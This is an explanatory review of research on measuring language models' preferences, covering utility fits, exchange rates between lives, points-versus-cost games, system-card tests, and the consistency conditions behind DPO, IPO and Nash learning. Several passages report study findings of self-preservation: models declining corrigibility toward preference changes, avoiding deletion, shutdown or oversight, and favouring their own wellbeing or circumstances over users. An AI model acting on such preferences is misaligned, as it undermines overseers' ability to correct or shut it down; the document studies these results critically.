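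Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processes a description of the outcome. The probes did little better than chance in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but almost as well as the directly fitted utilities in one with 70 billion. This shows that large models hold information that can be used to predict their choices. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether changing that information would change the choices, a test that Gilg and colleagues later ran on Gemma.

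### Choices that depend on position

Even the strongest models sometimes picked the same letter whichever option it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear favourite it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't let them state it. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the options records it as choosing each option half the time.

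As evidence, they show that utilities fit much better after averaging. They also report that GPT-4o, when choosing between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000, so the letter determined its choice only when the options were close in value.

A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, since it too would decide only close comparisons. Which explanation is right affects the size of the fitted gaps. Suppose a model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, x really scores 1 point above y, and whichever option comes first gains 3 points. The model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which implies a gap of 0.2 instead of 1. Averaging preserves the order of the two options but shrinks the gap between them. An analyst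 can recover the full gap by adding a term for position to the statistical model.

### Lotteries, money and power

To guide decisions under uncertainty, utilities must measure how strongly a chooser prefers one outcome to another. A chooser who maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, fitted a utility to each lottery, and compared it with this average. The difference tended to be smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between its size and the MMLU score. The trend was weaker when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by how likely each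 is to win.

The team also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. In more capable models, the utility of each starting point, such as working hard, more closely matched the value calculated from its possible endings. The match was worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work lower the chance of promotion.

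The team also tested what the models favoured. More capable models had more similar utilities, which the team attributes to overlapping training data. The team compared the models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals with those of politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, and most models clustered together on the left of the range. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, its discount rate fell as the delay grew, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting that people often show too. Larger models gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, but there was no such trend for other kinds of power.

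Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models accept changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had reversed. In larger models, futures that reversed a strong preference tended to have lower utilities than futures that reversed a weak one. They describe this as a decline in corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), but add that it doesn't show that current models resist being changed.

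They also posed open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the result from single-letter answers to free text, but the choice is still hypothetical. A later section covers the evidence on what models do when a choice has consequences.

### Exchange rates between lives

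The most widely quoted result concerns the value of lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes in which some number N of people from a given country are saved from terminal illness, and fitted a utility to each outcome as before. For each country X, they then fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N people from X) = a × ln N + b

where a and b are specific to the country. The logarithm means that each doubling of the number adds the same amount of utility. An exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of numbers at which their curves give equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o was "willing to trade off roughly 10 lives from the United States" for one from Japan. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. With years of healthy life in place of lives saved, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a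 middle-class American.

A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). A tenfold rate then requires a gap of 2.30 between their utilities for groups of the same size when a is 1, but only 0.46 when a is 0.2. If the variances are again 0.5, the model picks the favoured country 99% of the time in the first case, but only 68% in the second. A small a inflates the rate because it means that the model's utilities change little with group size.

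Readers who discussed the paper online objected to the words "willing to trade off". The phrase suggests that GPT-4o would advise an army to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, or would apply such a ratio when comparing charities or setting a company's safety standards. The experiment included none of these decisions. The researchers asked the model to choose an option by letter, fitted utilities to the letters, fitted curves to the utilities and calculated where the curves meet. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to put the model in simulated versions of such situations and vary the nationalities.

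The paper's first author replied that the curves fit very well, that the team left out cases where they did not, and that several ways of phrasing the question gave similar results. The author also defended the study of hypothetical judgements, arguing that most of us would worry if someone said they hated people from a certain country, even without proof that they would harm anyone. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously as a bias in what GPT-4o expresses, but it doesn't show that a ratio between fitted curves predicts the model's decisions.

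Another objection is that a model may be picking the more welcome of two pieces of news, rather than choosing whom to save. The prompt presents the options as observations about the world, and doesn't say that the people in the other option die. News that a thousand people in some country have been saved from a terminal illness also implies that a thousand people there had one, which may be more surprising in one country than in another. The first author confirmed that the team intended the options as news relative to an assumed background. In the paper, Mazeika and colleagues list as a limitation that this background can differ between models, but say that it causes little distortion in practice.

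One reader reran the experiment with the published code, but changed each option to say that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's preferences between countries became much weaker. The first author reported that letting the models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to one. The same reader tested GPT-4o-mini on healthy years of life and found that it valued them far more when they went to "you" than when the prompt added that "you" meant an AI assistant. So the finding that GPT-4o puts itself first may partly arise because the model doesn't take "you" to mean an AI.

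### Retraining utilities towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. In the simulation, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens for each of 12,746 forced choices between two outcomes, and each citizen voted for one outcome. The citizens' ages, jobs, incomes and other details came from American census data, and their party affiliations were assigned at random.

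The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the two letters the same probabilities as the citizens' vote shares. If p is the share of votes for option A, the loss for one question is

−p × log P(A) − (1 − p) × log P(B)

which is lowest when P(A) equals p. If four of the six citizens vote for A, the model should answer "A" two-thirds of the time. A second term in the loss kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values, in order to preserve its general abilities.

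On 2,550 questions the team had set aside, the model's agreement with the citizens' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its position on the policy proposals also moved away from the cluster of other models. In open questions, it named the outcome with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

The training changed answers to the same kind of question that the team used to measure utilities. The questions drew on only 373 outcomes, each appearing in about 68 questions on average, so the test pairs were new but their outcomes had almost certainly appeared in training. The shift on policy is better evidence that the change went beyond the training questions, though the drop from 36.6% to 30.0% suggests that free-text answers changed less than answers to the trained kind of question. Because a language model played the citizens, the result doesn't show that the new utilities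 match those of real Americans. Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Paying for an outcome with points

Forced choices between whole outcomes show which one a model favours, but not what it would give up to get it. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test this. The researchers, from Google and the London School of Economics, told models that they were playing a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3, would receive that many points, and should score as high as possible. In one version, picking 3 would also bring a brief pain of a stated intensity. In another, picking 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity, either on a numerical scale or in words from "extremely mild" upwards, and looked for the level at which a model began to give up points.

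The design assumes that people can compare unlike things by how much pain or pleasure each brings. If a model accepts mild pain for a point but refuses severe pain, it behaves as if it were weighing pain against points. Keeling and colleagues found that four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each had at least one condition in which most answers switched once the intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, even when that meant fewer points, and tended to choose points over pleasure of any intensity.

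As far as anyone knows, the models feel no pain in this game and only read about it in the prompt, so their answers may reflect what the word "pain" usually implies in text. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (*Beyond Mimicry*, 2025) cite cases in which models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

The team replaced pain and pleasure with things that could plausibly happen to an AI system. In five categories, picking 3 now led to a cut in computing capacity, restrictions on the model's capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. The stated intensity ran from 0, meaning nothing would happen, to 10. The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking each question 50 times at every intensity. This produced 550 answers for each of the 48 combinations of model and category.

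They found coherent trade-offs in only five combinations, weak ones in 17, and none in 26. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

### What counted as a coherent trade-off

For each combination, Mikaelson and colleagues calculated how often the model took the three points at each intensity. They counted a combination as coherent if it met three conditions. Intensity had to have a statistically significant effect in a logistic regression. Cohen's d between the lower intensities (0 to 5) and the higher ones (6 to 10) had to exceed 0.5. The frequency also had to change in only one direction, whether gradually or abruptly.

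When faced with capability restrictions, Gemini 2.5 Pro met the strictest version of these conditions, giving up the points more often as the restrictions grew. Choices changed abruptly in the other four combinations, which were GPT-4o with computing capacity, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with deletion. Opus 4.1 took the three points when the intensity of deletion was 0 and refused them from 1 upwards. Sonnet 4.5 took them up to an intensity of 4 and refused them from 5.

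The requirement that the frequency never reverse direction excludes many models that respond strongly to the cost. Suppose a model's true chance of taking the points is 90% at one intensity and 85% at the next. With 50 answers at each, the observed frequency will rise instead of fall in roughly one repetition in five, and a single reversal anywhere on the scale disqualifies the combination. On capability restrictions, GPT-4o's frequency varied by 90 percentage points and Cohen's d was 3.43, but the team classified the trade-off as weak because the transition was "unstable". Sonnet 4.5 received the same label with a range of 100 percentage points. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations.

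Cohen's d also depends on the intensity at which a model switches. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both switched completely on deletion, but d was 0.58 for Opus and 2.89 for Sonnet. Opus had already switched at an intensity of 1, so its answers at the lower intensities were nearly the same as at the higher ones. The five out of 48 combinations are therefore those that met a strict criterion, and many of the others still responded to the penalty.

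Other results support the team's scepticism. In the free time category, an intensity of 0 meant that the alternative offered fewer points and no free time, yet the regression implies that GPT-4o took the three points only about 10% of the time. The figure for shutdown is about the same. In both categories, GPT-4o seems to have reacted more to the mention of free time or shutdown than to the amount on offer, which is the kind of response the zero condition was meant to expose.

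Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid deletion only because a deleted player can't earn more points. They added a sentence saying this was the final round, which should remove that motive. The results didn't fit a purely strategic explanation, but this test was less precise than the main one because it had only ten answers at each intensity.

### Why the two designs disagree

Both experiments tested GPT-4o. Its choices between outcomes fitted a utility function with 92% accuracy, but only one of its six trade-offs in the points game counted as coherent. Much of this difference comes from the criteria. The Thurstonian model allows for noise and tests whether one ordering predicts most choices. Mikaelson and colleagues look at one drawback at a time and require a sizeable response that never reverses direction as the drawback becomes more intense. The results look more alike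 by a looser standard, since GPT-4o responded significantly to intensity in all six categories.

The designs also differ in how they treat a model that always makes the same choice. Opus 4.1 took the three points at every level of oversight, so it showed no trade-off and was counted among the 26. But its choices are complete and transitive, and a utility function that gives no weight to oversight fits them perfectly. A lack of trade-offs can mean that a model has no stable preference, that it cares only about points, or that the strongest incentive to give up points was too weak to change its choice.

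The instructions also differ, since the forced-choice prompt is a question about what the model would prefer, while the game sets a goal. A model trained to follow instructions has a reason to take the points whatever its other preferences, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the Claude models especially reluctant to deviate from the goal. The game also has no equivalent of swapping the order of the options, because 3 always earns the most points. A general preference for one of the numbers would therefore look like a preference for points or an aversion to the cost.

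### Preference tests in system cards

Anthropic runs versions of both designs on its own models and reports the results in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of task preferences and one of trade-offs involving the model's welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the first test, it compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. There are about 6.5 million possible pairs of that many tasks, so a test of this size depends on sampling them.

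Of the task features tested, helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted which tasks each model preferred. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model compared. It was also the first model with a significant positive correlation with agency, meaning that it favoured complex tasks that leave room to explore independently. One would expect Anthropic's training to produce a preference for helpful and harmless tasks. The preference for difficult tasks is harder to explain that way, though these correlations don't separate difficulty from other features that hard tasks share, such as length or novelty.

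A model's choices can depend on a task's wording as well as its content. Anthropic notes in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model shows no aversion to tasks presented coldly or contemptuously, and lists this as a behaviour not seen in earlier models. A low score from those earlier models could therefore have reflected the tone of the request.

The trade-off test has a model choose between helpfulness to the user and changes to its own circumstances. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more willing than previous models to give up some helpfulness for such changes. *Fable and Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5 card, reports that Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to put helpfulness first, and that its choices barely depended on how much was at stake. In the points game, choices that varied so little with the stakes would count as no trade-off.

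Even when Mythos 5 chose a change to its own circumstances, it tended to justify the choice by the benefit to the user. It cited such benefits in 73% of its choices, compared with at most 48% for the other models. Mowshowitz thinks these reasons really influenced the decisions. If so, counting every such choice as a preference for the model's own welfare would misread many of them.

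## What consistency do these methods take for granted?

The methods described so far all give each option a single score. These scores can describe a chooser accurately only if the chooser's answers are consistent with one another in certain ways. The answers come from the people who label the training pairs in DPO, and from the model in a utility fit.

### The seven conditions

Completeness requires that the chooser can compare every pair. A forced choice can't show that this condition fails, because it produces an answer for every pair. Preference datasets can hide failures too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "no preference", and that developers commonly discard pairs of similar quality. For example, the team that trained Llama 3 with DPO kept only pairs in which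 labellers had rated one answer as better or significantly better.

When a chooser's answers vary, transitivity has to be defined in terms of how often one option beats another. The usual version, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity sets a higher minimum. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C at least 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model requires a specific rate, which in this case is the 88% calculated earlier.

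Independence from other options means that the odds between two options stay the same when others are added or removed. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this an axiom of his theory of choice in 1959. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under this axiom, choosing x from x, y and z is as likely as first narrowing the list to x and y and then choosing x.

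The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails for near-duplicates. Suppose a listener chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony half the time, and the shop then stocks a second recording of the same symphony. If the listener likes both Beethoven recordings equally, Luce's axiom implies that the listener will now choose each of the three recordings a third of the time. But a second Beethoven recording gives the listener no reason to choose Debussy less often. The same problem can arise when labellers rank several answers and two of them are paraphrases of each other. If the distinctive answer comes first half the time and each paraphrase a quarter of the time, a model fitted to the first places gives the distinctive answer odds of 2 to 1 over either paraphrase. But labellers who saw only the distinctive answer and one paraphrase might split evenly.

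A common scale means that different kinds of question measure the same quantity in the same units. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, state this condition for prices that a language model estimates on behalf of a described person. If the model estimates that this person would pay at most $400 for a hotel room listed at $300, and at most $550 for another listed at $500, then the first room is worth $100 more than its price to that person and the second is worth $50 more. When asked what price change would make the two offers equally attractive, the model should therefore answer that the second room has to become $50 cheaper. An answer of $200 would still favour the first room, but it would not match the $50 difference implied by the earlier estimates.

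Stability across contexts means that an option keeps its score when the wording, the surrounding text or the order of questions changes. DPO's reward can differ from prompt to prompt, so DPO needs stable judgements only about answers to the same prompt. A later section covers how much models' choices change with context.

These methods assume a single chooser, meaning that one set of scores underlies all the answers. Rafailov and colleagues assume that one hidden reward generates every label, although the labels usually come from many people. This assumption can also fail for a single language model if it uses different preference orderings on different occasions.

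### Which method needs which condition

In the table, "automatic" means that the scores meet the condition whatever the model is like.

| Condition | DPO | Log-ratio reading | Inverse reinforcement learning | Thurstonian fit | Stated prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Automatic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Automatic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes | Automatic | Yes | Only with equal variances | No |
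| Independence from other options | Only for rankings | Automatic | Yes | No | Yes, for values |
| Common scale across question types | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stability across contexts | Within each prompt | To predict other prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single chooser | Yes | To infer one objective | Yes | Yes | No |

The log-ratio reading meets the first four conditions because it uses the probabilities of whole answers to give each answer one number, and numbers can always be put in order. Log ratios therefore cannot reveal a cycle, even in a model whose choices between pairs of answers contain many.

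Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward. Tan and colleagues call this Boltzmann rationality and note that it satisfies Luce's axiom. The any-two-models result showed that a language model's answers to a single prompt always fit this form for some reward. Stability is harder to satisfy, because researchers fit one scorer to answers from many prompts.

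Stated prices don't have to come from one person to be consistent, because averaging preserves consistency. If each person's prices are consistent, the average price difference between two items equals the difference between their average prices. Combining several people's pairwise choices can break their consistency, as the example of a cycle below shows.

### Consistent labels and consistent models

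The derivation of DPO assumes that the labellers are consistent, but it doesn't assume that the trained model will be. DPO changes the probabilities of answers to a prompt such as "Summarise this post". Asking the trained model which of two summaries it prefers is a different prompt, and nothing in the DPO loss ties the model's choice to the log ratios of the two summaries. The model's forced choices could therefore form cycles even if the labels were perfectly consistent.

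Inconsistent labels still produce an implicit reward that puts responses in a consistent order. An investigator needs several labels for each pair to check the labels' consistency, which most preference datasets don't have, and has to offer the model the same pairs repeatedly to check its consistency.

### A cycle that looks like indifference

Labellers' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people. One ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

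If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that could predict two-thirds for each pair would have a loss of 0.637. Raising A's score by 1 would lower the loss on A against B to 0.647, but raise it on C against A to 0.980. Munos and colleagues prove that, more generally, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers it is compared with, even if it gets the individual comparisons wrong. Here every average win rate is 50%, so the scores are equal.

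DPO has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that its optimal policy is the one that the best Bradley-Terry fit would produce, whether or not the labels follow that model. When the fitted rewards are equal, DPO returns the reference model. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the trained policy does too, so the log ratios between the two are all zero.

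Indifferent labellers produce the same result as labellers with clear preferences that form a cycle. Chen and colleagues show that when labellers split evenly on a pair, the ideal DPO policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers. An auditor therefore can't distinguish the two cases from the output alone, but can from the label frequencies, which are 50% for indifference and 67% for the cycle.

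The same cycle can produce a ranking if the answers are sampled unevenly. Suppose the model that writes the answers produces A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time, so labellers compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C. The best scores are now 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B, so C ranks above B although B beats C two times in three. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly, the scores depend on which answers the labellers compared.

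The strength of a cycle shows whether a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced it. Any ranking without ties agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in a mixture of rankings their frequencies add up to at most 2. A cycle in which each statement holds two-thirds of the time reaches this limit. If each held three-quarters of the time, at least some of the choosers would have to be inconsistent. The same limit applies to a single language model that switches between rankings. Chawla and colleagues test whether such switching explains apparent inconsistency.

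### Measuring the cyclic part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, a method that splits a set of comparisons into a ranking and a remainder made of cycles. It starts with a number for the strength of each comparison, such as the log odds of winning. It then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting those differences.

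When every pair has been compared equally often, an option's score is its average log odds against all the options, with its log odds against itself counted as zero. The table applies this to the less consistent chooser from the previous section, who picks money over a kayak 85% of the time, a kayak over a mug 75% and money over a mug 60%.

| Comparison | Log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
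| Money over kayak | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Kayak over mug | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Money over mug | 0.41 | 1.21 | −0.81 |

The size of each part is the sum of its squares, and the cyclic part makes up 45% of the total. For the more consistent chooser, who picks the money over the mug 95% of the time, it makes up only 0.03%. In the three-way cycle it makes up the whole total, because all the scores are zero while the log odds are 0.69 at each step around the loop. With complete indifference, both parts are zero. HodgeRank can therefore distinguish the three-way cycle from complete indifference, which DPO's output cannot.

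The chooser in the table is still transitive in the ordinary sense. A large cyclic part shows only that the odds for some pairs don't combine to give the odds for others, which is a weaker finding than intransitivity. With only 20 answers per pair, chance also contributes to the cyclic part, so researchers need a statistical test before they draw conclusions from a small one.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also separate cycles among three options from cycles that appear only in longer loops. Suppose many diners disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer any of the last three foods to any of the first three. The cycles are then local, and the ranking is reliable for options far apart but not for neighbours. If the longer loops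 dominate, even the broad order is doubtful.

Jiang and colleagues warn against treating every cycle as an error. A group can produce a cycle by majority vote, and so can a single person who judges by several criteria. Someone who compares three flats in pairs, each time preferring the one that is better on at least two of rent, size and location, can end up with the same cycle as the three labellers.

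### Scoring answers by their average win rate

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which doesn't assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They were mainly concerned with unanimous labels, which let DPO's implicit gap grow without limit. IPO keeps the penalty for leaving the reference model but rewards each answer by its average win rate against a pool of answers. At the optimum,

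β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = average win rate of y + a constant for the prompt

Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model and the pool give them equal probability, and every labeller prefers the first. An answer counts as winning half the time against itself, so the average win rates are 75% and 25%, and the implicit gap is 0.5. The trained policy gives the first answer 62% of the time with a beta of 1, and 99% of the time with a beta of 0.1. DPO would push the probability to 100% whatever the beta.

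IPO trains the model on labelled pairs without calculating win rates. The loss for each pair is the squared difference between the gap in log ratios and a fixed target of 1/(2β). Agreement among labellers can't push the gap beyond this target, and conflicting labels pull it back towards zero.

The drawback is that an implicit gap no longer gives the odds of one answer beating the other. It is a difference between average win rates, which depend on the other answers in the pool. Adding several weak answers that A beats easily and B doesn't would widen the gap between A and B, even if nobody changed their mind about either.

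IPO doesn't solve the problem of cycles either. In the three-way cycle, every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so IPO also returns the reference model. IPO drops one assumption about how scores produce choices but still gives each answer a single score.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also describe a case where IPO and DPO choose different answers. A, B and C form a cycle in which A beats B 99% of the time, and D beats each of them 75% of the time. With a beta of 0.1, IPO favours D, but they report that DPO favours A because of its near-certain win over B. This is hard to reconcile with the rule Munos and colleagues prove, that the best Bradley-Terry scores follow the order of the average win rates if labellers compare all pairs equally often. Those averages are 69% for D and 50% for A. The reported difference may come from uneven sampling or unfinished training. All the paper's IPO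 experiments use three or four possible answers and no language model.

### Training without a score

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most theoretical work on the subject turns differences in score into choice probabilities, and so rules out cycles that human feedback may contain. Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, does not use scores. It trains a preference model that takes two answers together as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium.

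In the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. DPO returns the reference model, which has probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and loses 58% of the time to a policy that always answers C. In practice, Munos and colleagues penalise policies for moving away from the reference model, and this penalty pulls the equilibrium towards that model. They prove that exactly one equilibrium exists with the penalty.

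They argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size each care about a different one of the three comparisons. A policy that maximises only the Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same answer, and that answer changes when one group grows from 30% to 37% of the population. In both cases, the Nash policy gives each of the three answers between 30% and 37% of the time. The difference is smaller in ordinary training because the penalty in RLHF also makes the policy change gradually.

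The main drawback for extracting preferences is that a Nash policy's probabilities no longer rank the answers. Suppose A now beats B 90% of the time, while B still beats C and C still beats A two-thirds of the time. In the equilibrium without a penalty, C's probability rises to 55% and A's falls to 23%, even though A has become stronger. C gains because it beats A, and because B, the answer that beats C, now loses to A more often. An auditor can still compute log ratios for such a policy, but they don't measure how much people like each answer.

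Nash learning also needs more computation, because the policy is trained against another policy throughout. Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best version beat a model trained by conventional reinforcement learning 60% of the time, while a version trained only against itself did so 49% of the time. The researchers caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the methods learned from different scorers. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) use other training algorithms to find the same kind of equilibrium.

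A preference model that processes answers in pairs is slow for large sets, because 16 answers make 120 pairs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a faster design, the General Preference Model, which processes each answer once and assigns it a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per answer, one can picture the answers on a circle, where each beats any answer less than half a turn behind it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle.

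The circle has no room for a fourth answer that beats all three, because they would all have to lie within half a turn behind it. Longer lists of numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for an overall winner. Their own model therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic term:

strength of A over B = score(A) − score(B) + cyclic term(A, B)

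This is the same split as in HodgeRank, but here a neural network learns both parts and can apply them to new answers. An auditor could extract the score, but would have to report the cyclic term with it, since the score alone can predict the wrong winner. On a benchmark for reward models, the combined model was more accurate than Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model, and it did particularly well on ties. The gain was 1.23% in the example that Huang and colleagues highlight. This small gain suggests that a single score already captures most of what the benchmark measures.

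### Values that may not be comparable

Tan and colleagues object to scores on more basic grounds. They argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for weighing them. Their example is a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good, which Tan and colleagues call a preferential gap. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate human preferences.

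A small improvement to one option can distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. If the two countries were equally good, an extra $1,000 for moving should make the person choose to move, but someone with a preferential gap may remain just as undecided. Suppose someone picks the improved offer over the original 95% of the time, and is split evenly between the original offer and staying. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to pick the improved offer over staying at least 95% of the time, but a person with a preferential gap might still be split evenly between those two.

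Allowing labellers to declare a tie doesn't solve this, because a tie could mean that the answers are equally good or that the labeller can't compare them. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of DPO that learn from ties. Both push the difference in implicit reward between tied answers towards zero, so they treat every tie as indifference. Tan and colleagues suggest representations that leave some pairs unranked, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number. These can record a preferential gap, but an AI system that has to act then needs another rule for choosing.

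The usual reply is that a noisy utility function can be useful without being exactly true. Tan and colleagues partly agree, noting that a utility function is more compact than a long list of comparisons, which offers little guidance in new situations. But they object that these models treat the noise as random, while people often depart from rational choice in systematic ways. If the wording of a question pushes everyone towards the same answer, collecting more answers makes the estimated utility more precise but no more accurate.

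Studies of human choice give the reply some support. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people sometimes make intransitive choices. But these are most common between options of nearly equal value, according to research reviewed by Ford and colleagues. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober found that serious violations of transitivity are rare once the analysis allows for noise in people's answers. If cycles mostly involve options of similar value, a utility function can still predict choices between options that are far apart in value.

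This evidence supports transitivity more than completeness. Most such experiments make people choose, even between options they can't compare. Someone who picks at random in those cases will produce frequencies near 50%, which a noisy utility function fits easily. The studies also concern individuals, so they don't show that labels pooled from many people are transitive, and they can't show whether a language model's choices are.

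## Can one utility function explain a model's choices?

Chawla and colleagues investigated this question with seven open-weight language models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, using four tasks with 50 items each. Two of the tasks were the comparisons of jokes and of city populations mentioned earlier. In the other two, the models chose which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Only the city and isotope tasks have correct answers; the other two call for a judgement.

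Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, with the items in both orders and with four wordings of the question. These were two phrasings, each with and without a role for the model to play, such as a professional comedian. Randomly drawn letters labelled the options.

### Testing for a single noisy ordering

The test measures how far a model's choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by average win rate and looked at every set of three. If A ranks above B and B above C, the deficit is

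max( P(A over B), P(B over C) ) − P(A over C)

or zero if this comes out negative. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C only 65% of the time, the deficit is 15 percentage points. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triples.

Even a perfectly consistent chooser would show some deficit, because each win rate comes from a limited number of answers. To find out how much, the team simulated a chooser with one ordering. They fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. The curve could take any shape, as long as a wider gap never lowered the predicted rate. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with as many answers per pair as the real data had, and calculated the deficit for each set.

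The real deficit was larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ordering can explain such choices, whatever the noise. Their simulated chooser has equally noisy preferences about every item, so the test doesn't rule out a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, which is what Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

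Pooling answers to different wordings could also create inconsistency, so the team repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The deficit exceeded the simulated average every time. For Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, the excess was only 0.02 percentage points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, it was 9.2 points, and most values lay between 1 and 8.

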